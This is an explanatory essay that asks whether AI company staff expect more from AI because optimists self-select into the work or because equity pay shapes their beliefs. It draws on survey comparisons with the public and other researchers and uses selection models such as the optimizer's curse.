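# Why AI Builders Are Optimistic: Self-Selection or the Effect of Pay

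## What is the difference between sorting and being changed by pay?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People who found, lead or work at these companies ("builders") tend to expect more from the technology than other people do. For example, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

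Optimists may seek out work in AI, and employers may seek out optimists. Or the work may make people optimistic, because many builders own stock in their company and a person who stands to gain from a belief may come to hold it.

Ruth and Karim are imaginary engineers at an AI company. Ruth read about AI as a student, decided it had an 80% chance of turning out well for the world, and applied for that reason. Karim applied because the problems were interesting and the office was close to home, and at the time he put the chance at 60%. The company gave him stock, and two years later he also says 80%. A survey would now record the same answer from both. To tell them apart, someone would need to have asked them before they joined, because Karim's memory of his earlier opinion may have shifted toward his current one.

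### Sorting and the pay effect

Ruth is an example of sorting, the process by which people with certain beliefs end up in certain work. It happens partly through their own choice, partly through screening, in which an employer hires people with particular beliefs or motives, and partly through attrition, in which those who disagree leave. In 1987 the psychologist Ben Schneider described much the same cycle, which he called attraction, selection and attrition. He argued that it makes the members of an organisation more and more alike, as Jackson and Chung recount in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008).

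There is anecdotal evidence that all of this happens at AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and those at the companies mentioned that "deep believers" often move there from academia. Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, believes the company screens for altruistic people, according to the essay *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up equity (pay in company stock or options) to leave Anthropic. Attrition like this slightly shifts the average opinion among the remaining staff, though none of them has changed their mind.

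Karim, by contrast, shows a pay effect if his stock made him more hopeful. A pay effect is a change in a person's belief caused by having a financial stake in its truth. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means seeking and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Karim may do this without lying or noticing, for instance by finishing the hopeful article and dropping the gloomy one halfway. The definition deliberately excludes other effects of the job, such as growing more hopeful because of something he saw in the laboratory.

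### Optimism about what?

The word "optimism" runs together at least four beliefs, and a person can hold one of them without the others.

Optimism about speed is the expectation that AI will become very capable soon, while optimism about outcomes is the expectation that advanced AI will turn out well and that people will manage its risks. The two can differ greatly in the same person. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but that it was "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems were mature enough to wield it. He also professed a deep belief that people would prevail.

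Among AI experts more widely, beliefs about how fast AI will advance and beliefs about how it will turn out are related but not the same. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 42% of respondents agreed that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Opinions about how far away AGI is correlated strongly with other beliefs, so asking only about speed gives some information about the outcomes experts expect, but not reliable information.

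Optimism about one's company is the expectation that one's employer will do well. Equity bears most directly on this belief, because the stock pays off if the company succeeds. Short of a general disaster, it pays the same whether or not society copes with what the company sells.

The last kind of optimism is the belief that things will go better because one is involved. People can believe this and still be pessimistic about outcomes. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) criticizes leaders of AI companies who admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity and add that they can race more safely than their competitors. Zarkesh joined Anthropic on the premise that people who understood the risks should be the ones developing the technology, but came to worry that this premise makes compromises on safety easier to justify, because if the company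 is the one most likely to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead.

People can also sort into AI companies because they are pessimistic about outcomes. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but that careful people can make it less likely, has a strong motive to apply. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes them as people who knew AI was dangerous when they joined, and even joined because of it. This kind of sorting would fill a company with people who are optimistic about their own influence but not about much else.

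### Splitting the gap in two

For any one of these beliefs, the gap between builders and outsiders equals the difference that existed before the builders joined plus the change that joining caused.

Let *B* be the average belief of builders today and *O* the average belief of outsiders today. Let *C* be what those same builders would believe today if they had never joined. Then

*B* − *O* = (*C* − *O*) + (*B* − *C*)

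The part *C* − *O* is sorting, and *B* − *C* is the effect of joining. The equation requires no assumptions about people. It holds for any value of *C* because *C* is added once and subtracted once.

Statisticians use the same identity for medicines and training courses. They write *D* = 1 for people who received a treatment and *D* = 0 for people who did not, *Y*₁ for a person's outcome with the treatment and *Y*₀ for the same person's outcome without it. The observed difference between the groups, as in *Selection Problem*, a textbook section on the subject, is then

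(E[*Y*₁ | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*₀ | *D* = 1]) + (E[*Y*₀ | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*₀ | *D* = 0])

where E[…] is an average over the group named after the bar. The left-hand bracket is the effect on those who received the treatment. The right-hand bracket is selection bias, the difference that would have existed anyway. For builders, "treatment" means joining the company, and selection bias is sorting.

In an invented example, outsiders put the chance of a good outcome at 60%, and builders put it at 80%, up from 74% before they joined. If the builders would still say 74% today had they not joined, sorting accounts for 14 points of the 20-point gap (74 − 60) and change accounts for the other 6 (80 − 74).

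Other histories produce the same gap:

| Imagined history | Outsiders today | Builders before joining | Builders today | Sorting | Change from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is like Ruth | 60 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The example above | 60 | 74 | 80 | 14 | 6 |
| Everyone is like Karim | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| The job sobers its recruits | 60 | 85 | 80 | 25 | −5 |

The two parts can have opposite effects, as in the bottom row. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter on cause and effect, has an example with ten imaginary Covid patients and a doctor who knows exactly whom a ventilator will help. The doctor puts five patients on ventilators, which add an average of 4.4 years to their lives. These patients still live an average of 0.4 years less than the other five because they were much sicker to begin with. Someone who compared only the two groups would wrongly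 conclude that ventilators shorten lives.

Nobody can observe *C*, because the builders did join. Their answers from before they joined can stand in for it, but only if nothing else would have changed their views since then. Suppose that outsiders stood at 57% when the builders joined and have since risen to 60%, because AI products got better and people noticed. The builders would presumably have risen by about 3 points as well, wherever they worked. In that case *C* is 77, sorting accounts for 17 points, and joining accounts for 3. The original split into 14 and 6 assumes that outsiders stood at 60% all along.

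Departures can also raise the average. Suppose ten recruits arrive with an average of 70%, and two of them, both at 54%, find that they do not fit in and leave. The remaining eight average 74%, the figure in the example, even though nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who compared all new recruits (70%) with current staff (80%) would report a rise of 10 points, of which 4 came from attrition. A researcher who followed the same individuals would count those 4 points as sorting.

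It does not account for people who change their minds and then leave. Zarkesh left Anthropic in part because of lost confidence that its existence made the world better, and the former employees in Huxiu's article had lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Suppose ten recruits start at 74%, nine rise to 80%, and the tenth falls to 40% and quits. The job appears to have added 6 points if we count only current staff, but the average for all ten rose by only 2. Even a correct average for everyone who joined would apply only to the sort of person who joins. A sceptic placed in the same job might change their view a great deal or not at all.

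### Why the six points are not all pay

Besides pay, people who join an AI company get inside information, new colleagues and work to defend. Any one of these could have moved the builders from 74% to 80%, even on a fixed salary with no stock.

The most respectable explanation for builders' optimism is the information they have. They see systems before the public does, and they watch each generation succeed where the last one failed. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues attributed the difference from academia largely to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", including the memory of past objections that turned out to be false. If that is the cause, outsiders who saw the same things would change their views too. But information need not make people more hopeful. Axios reported in November 2026, as Parekh relayed in *AI* (2026), that many employees of Anthropic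 and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Working at an AI company could thus make a person more optimistic about the speed of progress but less optimistic about its outcomes.

People take many of their opinions from those around them, including colleagues. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said that people at similar institutions tended to think alike. Company employees said that their leaders encouraged discussion of AI improving itself, while a professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". This evidence is only suggestive, because just 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and sorting would also make colleagues think alike.

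The habit of defending one's work is harder to separate from pay, since it too is motivated reasoning. But its motive is the wish to have spent one's years well, so someone with no stock could reason in the same way. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) summarises an example from Zarkesh's letter. When OpenAI published data on how its models' training was going, people at Anthropic would find it easier to see a competitive tactic than a sincere offer of cooperation. If OpenAI were sincere about safety, they would have to ask again whether Anthropic's pushing of the frontier did the world any good. Zarkesh recognised only after leaving how much such reasoning had shaped their own judgement, and thought that biases are harder to see among clever, well-meaning colleagues who share them.

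Isolating the effect of pay requires varying it while holding the rest of the job fixed. If the company randomly gave half its new engineers cash in place of stock, the two halves would be alike at the start, apart from luck, so sorting could not explain a later difference between them. If the engineers with cash then went from 74% to 78% and those with stock went from 74% to 80%, stock would account for 2 of the 6 points. The other 4 would come from everything else about working there, including the salary.

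### What people believe and what they say

The numbers so far have stood for beliefs, but a survey collects answers, and pay can make people guarded about what they say without changing what they believe. If the builders who answer 80% privately think 77%, then 3 points of the apparent 6-point change come from guarded answers and the other 3 from a change of mind.

AI companies have a way to buy employees' silence. According to Huxiu, they may let departing employees keep their vested equity (stock the employees already own) only if the employees sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Anyone who expects such terms has a reason to be cautious well before leaving. Not all employees are this cautious, though. When Coxon resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing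 towards catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Outsiders guard their speech too. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of runaway AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at an AI company thought that academics feared for their funding. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies that depend on investors have an incentive to overpromise. Builders and outsiders could therefore disagree more in public than in private about how fast AI will progress, because both have reasons to adjust what they say.

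### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Sorting and the pay effect can both operate at once. In the worked example, sorting accounts for 14 of the 20 points, and pay may well account for some of the other 6. Both can also affect the same person, who may arrive hopeful and grow more hopeful as their stock vests.

Neither explanation shows that the optimists are wrong, because whether advanced AI turns out well depends on the technology and what people do with it, not on how anyone formed their expectations. Ruth may have applied early because she had understood the evidence early. Karim may have reached 80% for bad reasons and still be closer to the truth than he was at 60%.

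The origin of a belief affects how much other people should learn from it. If a company hired a thousand builders partly because they agreed with one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently. An outsider may learn a good deal about AI from the part of Karim's 80% that comes from what he saw at work, but nothing from any part that comes from his stock. An outsider who could remove the part due to money would not have a reason to become pessimistic as a result, and would still have to weigh the rest.

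## Are AI builders more optimistic than other people?

Builders expect much faster progress than other people do. Whether they also expect better outcomes depends on the outcome and the comparison group. AI researchers in general see more benefit in AI than the public does. But researchers in industry and universities have similar views on catastrophe, and some of the starkest warnings come from people who run AI companies.

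### Speed

The most direct evidence on how soon people expect AI to advance comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues put largely the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's staff. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The question was only about what would be technically possible, whether or not employers chose to use it.

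Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can already do, but very different answers about the future and about how much time AI saves them.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes | 39% yes |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 75% on average | 28% on average (people with jobs) |
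| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | over half yes | 5% yes (people with jobs) |
| Does a task take you a quarter of the time or less with AI? | 59% yes | 26% yes (people who use AI at work) |
| US economic growth in 2030, calculated from people's answers | 17.1% (median) | 5.4% (median) |

The researchers calculated the growth rates in the bottom row by feeding each person's survey answers into Anthropic's own economic model. Nobody in the survey forecast these rates directly. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for more of the difference in these rates than anything else, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

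The Nobel question gives the cleanest comparison because both groups judged the same event, whereas the questions about people's own work compare different jobs. A programmer at Anthropic and a nurse in a care home could agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers about their own work. Work at Anthropic has also changed more than work elsewhere. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August, interactive AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves, worked six hours there for every hour worked by employees. An employee who expects AI to cover 75% of the job by 2030 may be extending a trend they already see in their own work.

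The two samples have different weaknesses. The polling firm Morning Consult drew the adults from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers dropped those answers. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Anthropic polled its staff internally and did not weight the results, so they would be skewed if the most enthusiastic employees were the most likely to reply.

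However, only a very large bias could account for the whole 52-point gap. If half the staff ignored the poll, and those who ignored it had the same views as the public, the true figure for staff would be 65%, still 26 points higher than the public's.

A bigger limitation is that Anthropic is one company, and its leaders predict very rapid progress. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at Oxford that humans and AI working together would make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Jack Clark makes prediction in Oxford address* (2026). He also said that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028. Staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind might be less optimistic.

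Sacher and colleagues think that staff and the public differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of how it affects employment. Their reason is that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Experience is a plausible explanation, but the simplest version of it does not fit well. If staff knew about abilities that the public had overlooked, they should have rated today's AI more highly too. They may instead have learned from watching the systems improve, which would affect their forecasts more than their view of the present. The study's main findings do not separate new employees from long-serving ones or large stockholders from small ones, so they show that there is a gap but not whether self-selection or pay produced it.

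Experts outside the companies seem to fall somewhere between Anthropic's staff and the public, though the evidence is rougher. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. That is far below 75%, but the experts were forecasting AI use across the whole country, while Anthropic's staff were estimating how much of their own work AI would be able to do. Academics have also doubted the method the companies have relied on most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce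 AGI.

Timing may explain some of this difference. When Morning Consult repeated its questions with 7,613 adults in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month. If opinion can shift that much in a month, the views academics held a year or two ago are a poor guide to what they think now.

### Benefits

Many members of the public accept that AI will be powerful but doubt they will gain from it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported on a survey of more than 7,300 US adults in October 2026. Their overall sentiment about AI was slightly negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. They expected AI to grow the economy but did not expect it to create jobs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every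 state. The most common hope was that AI would cure diseases such as cancer, which 48% put among their top three hopes.

The optimism of Anthropic's staff about the speed of AI progress may well make them more pessimistic about jobs. They expect AI to do far more of their work than other Americans expect it to do of theirs, and in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their work also expect more unemployment.

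Experts are nonetheless more hopeful than the public about AI's effects overall. In September 2025 Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, director of science and society research at the Pew Research Center, about Pew's surveys of both groups. Their views differed sharply. The experts were deeply optimistic, while the public feared that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could control it. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that both groups still wanted more regulation.

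In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world who had published AI papers, a much larger sample than Pew's. They took some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public so that they could compare the answers. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

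Almost all of this disagreement is about benefits. When asked about harms, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without their consent, and cybercrime. The public chose worse customer service fourth, while researchers chose reduced social contact.

Most of these researchers were not builders, since 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The more relevant comparison, between researchers at firms and the rest, gives mixed results. Those at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as one would expect if builders were more optimistic. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% of those at universities and research organisations), or jobs (9% against 7%). Industry researchers were nearly as likely as academics (43% against 47%) to think that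 AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work, a rule that would be expensive for the industry researchers' employers.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that the public was less positive than researchers about AI's benefits. This runs against their conclusion that "distance lends enchantment", a phrase from the sociology of science for the idea that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. They do show that researchers' opinions are more varied than the public debate suggests.

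The low response rate is a serious problem. The team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% finished it, and the analysis uses about 4%. Researchers with strong feelings about AI's place in society were presumably more willing to respond. The questionnaire was available only in English. The comparison is also between a worldwide sample from 2024 and a British one from 2023, though the team found no large differences between its UK respondents and the others. These problems probably don't explain the 30-point gap on the balance of benefits and risks, but they might explain the small differences between firms and universities.

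Another study that O'Donovan and colleagues describe suggests that even AI researchers' views are too mixed to sum up as "more optimistic". Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much benefit and risk they saw in AI. Scientists were much more likely to be simply positive (20.6%, against 4.4% of the public). But the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high benefits and high risks, compared with 21.2% of the public. The public included more sceptics and far more people with no clear view.

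### Catastrophe

Sacher and colleagues asked about AI's capabilities, adoption, and autonomy, the time it saves, and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones. They did not ask about catastrophe, the outcome that people argue about most, so the study with the best sample of builders does not show whether builders are more optimistic about it than other people.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* does compare occupations on this question. Severin Field, who ran the survey, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

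| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

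Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, by 0.30 points on the five-point scale. This is the result that comes closest to showing that builders are more optimistic about outcomes, and it is very weak. To two decimal places, every industry average in Field's results is a whole number divided by 14, every safety average is a whole number divided by 7, and every academic average is a whole number divided by 55. The comparison therefore probably rests on 14 people from industry, 7 safety researchers and 55 academics. Ratings of this statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error of the difference between industry and academia is

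1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36

which is more than the difference itself. If the two professions held identical views, samples of this size would still differ by 0.30 or more about 40% of the time.

The gap of 1.70 points between safety researchers and academics is too large to be due to chance, even with only seven people in one group. But Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge, for people who already wanted to work on AI safety. Their answers provide little evidence about safety staff at AI companies, who are also builders and might be more or less worried than their colleagues.

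The "industry" category is also broad, covering any engineer or researcher in AI or a related field, including people who have never worked on a frontier model. Field's industry respondents doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, and were if anything more doubtful than the academics. They seem unlike Anthropic's staff, so their views on catastrophe are not a safe guide to what people at Anthropic think.

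AI researchers can look calm or alarmed depending on how a survey question is worded. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% of researchers gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Yet in an earlier survey of AI authors by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, as Field recounts. The two results are compatible because someone who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fraud, which is happening now, and would name only fraud when asked for one worry.

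The 3% figure also depends on how the answers were categorised. O'Donovan's team counted existential risk (3.4%) separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories, which is still a minority but well above 3%. The team criticises the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and notes that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The criticism is fair when the survey's numbers are used as forecasts, but they are still useful as a record of what researchers say they expect, which is what matters here.

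Builders also give their views in interviews. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many technologists. Of the 209 conclusions that guests reached about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Guests were more optimistic about employment, with 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones. These totals do not measure how common either attitude is, because one guest can supply several conclusions and the host chooses the guests. They also do not show whether the optimistic conclusions came from builders. The researchers recorded each speaker's profession, but in their main results they use it only to check that professional differences do not explain another finding, that pessimists give more reasons for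 their conclusions.

Their work is more helpful on what the two sides disagree about. They traced each dispute over existential risk to the claims at its root. About 40% of these claims concerned cause and effect, such as whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. Another 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present facts, and 11% were value judgements. Optimists and pessimists therefore mostly agree about what AI is like today, as Anthropic's staff and the public do. They disagree about things nobody can check yet, where temperament, colleagues or money can most easily influence a person's judgement.

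### Alarm inside the companies

AI builders are not simply optimists, since their leaders also warn of disaster. In the Oxford speech, Clark predicted a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year but also described human extinction as a real possibility. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has expressed doubts about whether society is mature enough for the technology, and other leaders have admitted that the odds of disaster are sizable.

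According to Field, Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, whereas the academic Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit the stereotype of the optimistic builder and the pessimistic outsider, but LeCun also disagrees completely with Clark, who has built AI at a large company too.

An executive's warning about AI is not straightforward evidence of private pessimism, because it can also serve the company's interests. Saying that a product might end the human race implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. The warning can also support the argument that a careful company, such as the executive's own, should build it.

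Alarm among ordinary employees is more telling, because they have less to gain from expressing it and, if they own stock, something to lose. The best evidence here is the Axios report on employees who doubted that their strongest models were safe to release. But Axios gave no figure beyond "many", and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The doubts Axios reported were also about particular models the employees had seen, and someone can think a model is unsafe to release this year and still expect AI to turn out well in the end.

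At least at Anthropic, there is a large gap in expectations about the speed of AI progress that self-selection or pay might explain. Researchers and the public differ widely on AI's benefits, but there are only hints of a difference between researchers at firms and those elsewhere. It is not clear that builders are more optimistic than other experts about the risk of catastrophe. Comparing averages may also be misleading. If half of a company's staff put the chance of disaster at 2% and the other half put it at 30%, their average is 16%. A survey that published only averages would show the same result for a university department in which everyone says 16%, even though the company would include some of the least and most worried people in the field.

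## How can choice of work alone fill a field with optimists?

A company's staff can be far more optimistic about AI than the people they were chosen from, even if everyone has weighed the evidence honestly and money has changed nobody's mind. This can happen simply because people disagree about AI and those who expect more from it are more willing to work on it. A simple model shows how large the effect can be and that, surprisingly, higher salaries can make a workforce less optimistic.

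### A threshold for joining

Suppose that everyone able to work in AI makes an honest estimate of its net value to the world, meaning its benefits minus its harms. The estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average person therefore thinks AI will do as much harm as good, and about two thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. Joining an AI company has a cost, such as long hours or giving up a pleasant job. People join if their estimate is greater than this cost, *c*. Then

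share who join = 1 − Φ(*c*)

mean estimate of those who join = φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*))

Here Φ(*c*) is the share of people whose estimates are below *c*, and φ(*c*) = e^(−*c*²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at *c*. To get the mean, we add up every estimate *x* above *c*, weighted by φ(*x*), and divide by the share who join. The weighted sum equals φ(*c*) because the slope of the curve at *x* is −*x*φ(*x*).

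When the cost of joining is 1, about 16% of people join, and their mean estimate is 0.2420/0.1587, or 1.53. The other 84% average −0.29 because the optimists have joined.

| Cost of joining | Share who join | Mean of those who join | Mean of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2.37 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| −1 | 84% | 0.29 | −1.53 |

A negative cost means that the job is attractive enough for people to take it unless they think AI will do considerable harm.

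The same arithmetic applies to Ruth and Karim's company. Suppose that people who could do the work put the chance of a good outcome at 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If only people whose estimates are more than one standard deviation above that average join, the staff's average estimate will be 60 + 1.53 × 13, or about 80%. Sorting alone could account for the whole 20-point gap.

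Sorting can produce a large gap without being very selective. Suppose a company hired at random from the 43% of US adults who are most optimistic about AI's speed. That group includes all of the 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 in the survey by Sacher and colleagues, so 91% of the company's staff (39/43) would expect one too, the same share as at Anthropic. The size of the gap is therefore no argument against sorting, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were so optimistic before they joined.

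AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applied similar reasoning to a collection of predictions made well before today's AI systems. The median researcher working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts could not rule out that the AGI researchers knew more or were thinking wishfully. But if sorting was the cause, most of the resulting bias should be among the AGI researchers because they were the smaller group. The table shows the same asymmetry. When 16% join, they end up 1.53 above the overall average, while everyone else ends up only 0.29 below it. Despite being the smaller group, AGI researchers made 13 of the collection's 41 public predictions since 2000, while other AI researchers made 16.

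### Why higher salaries can dilute optimism

Suppose the company now raises salaries enough to offset the cost of joining, which falls from 1 to 0. Half of the people who could do the work now join, and their mean estimate is 0.80 instead of 1.53. The people who would have joined anyway still average 1.53, but the raise brings in more than twice as many people with estimates between 0 and 1, who average 0.46. In the example's percentages, the staff's average falls from about 80% to 70%.

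This result does not depend on the bell curve. Everyone who joins only because of the raise has a lower estimate than everyone who would have joined without it, so they lower the average. People like Ruth, who believe in the work, will take a badly paid job at an AI company, but people like Karim will take one only if it pays well.

A pay effect would do the opposite, because employees with more money at stake would become more hopeful. Both could happen at once. In the example, pay would have to add more than nine points to each employee's belief just to keep the average at 80%. A researcher who found equally optimistic staff at a company that paid well and one that paid badly might conclude that money had no influence on beliefs, when recruitment had hidden a large one.

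The dilution depends on whom the company hires. If it has jobs for only 16% of the pool and picks at random from the half who apply, average optimism is still 0.80. If it picks the most optimistic applicants, it hires the same people it would have had at the lower salary, and the average returns to 1.53.

The extra pay must also be worth as much to pessimists as to optimists. That is plausible for cash, but stock is worth more to someone who expects the company to succeed, so offering more of it may raise the share of optimists instead of lowering it. Cash could do the same if the people who care most about money were also the most hopeful about AI.

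### Overrating what one has chosen

In the threshold model, the people who join are more optimistic than others, but not necessarily wrong. They would be wrong if AI's true net value were 0 and people's estimates differed only because of random errors. The errors would average zero across the whole population, but the people who join would be those whose errors happened to be large and positive, so they would overrate AI by 1.53 on average.

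*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, by the economist Eric Van den Steen (2004), shows that when people choose among uncertain options, they overrate what they choose, on average. In the basic model, each person picks the action they think most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick an action they have overrated than one they have underrated. They make no error in logic, because they start from different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence.

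Each person in such a group also believes that their own choice is at least as good as anyone else's, and that the others overrate theirs. If engineers choose employers in this way, the staff of three rival AI companies could each sincerely believe that their own company is the most likely to develop AI safely, though at most one of the three groups would be right.

Experience may not correct this kind of optimism. According to Van den Steen, the same process leads people to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. An engineer will think the plan was good if a safety project works, but blame bad luck if it fails. Van den Steen's earlier paper on the same idea, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), shows how such biases hinder learning.

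Having more options makes the problem worse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied how decision-makers can be disappointed even when their estimates are unbiased. In one example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three alternatives are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. A student choosing among three careers in this way should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, and a student choosing among ten by 1.54.

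People could allow for this, but experiments suggest that they often don't. Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova ran four studies with students and managers for *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, and found that both groups were too optimistic about the alternatives they chose. The effect was stronger when there were many alternatives, their true values were close together and people were less certain of those values. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* illustrates the finding with a manager who picks the product she thinks will sell best and plans production for 58,000 units. She has probably picked a good product, but will probably sell fewer units than she planned for.

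These studies separate overoptimism from motivated reasoning. Someone who wants to justify a choice has a reason to overrate it after making it. The process that Tong and colleagues describe leads people to overrate an option before they choose it, when they have nothing to justify. An engineer could therefore arrive on the first day with inflated hopes for the company and no stock. The act of deciding may also add some confidence, which is the subject of *When deciding creates overconfidence* (2025). That increase would come from the decision to join rather than from pay. One of the harms the paper lists is that overconfident people may stop looking for information too soon, which would make them slow to discover that they were wrong.

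Smith and Winkler would have these optimists correct their estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine a new estimate with what they already believed. Suppose an engineer thinks that the true values of projects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and knows that her estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. If a project looks worth 2, she should believe that it is worth 1. With this correction, she would not be disappointed on average.

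Van den Steen's agents would see no need for such a correction, because each thinks their own prior is right. The disagreement is about why people's estimates differ. If the cause is random error, people who take their own estimates at face value are making an innocent statistical mistake. If people start from different priors, nobody has made a mistake by their own standards, but an outsider should still expect them to be too optimistic about whatever they chose. Opinions about AI probably differ for both reasons.

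### When one optimist is enough

The winner's curse is a well-known case of the same problem. Several bidders in an auction each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the other bidders may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item, and all of them thought it was worth less. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) appeared in a series on anomalies, which are results that are hard to explain if people choose rationally. The curse is an anomaly because a rational bidder would offer only what the item is likely to be worth given that nobody else values it as highly.

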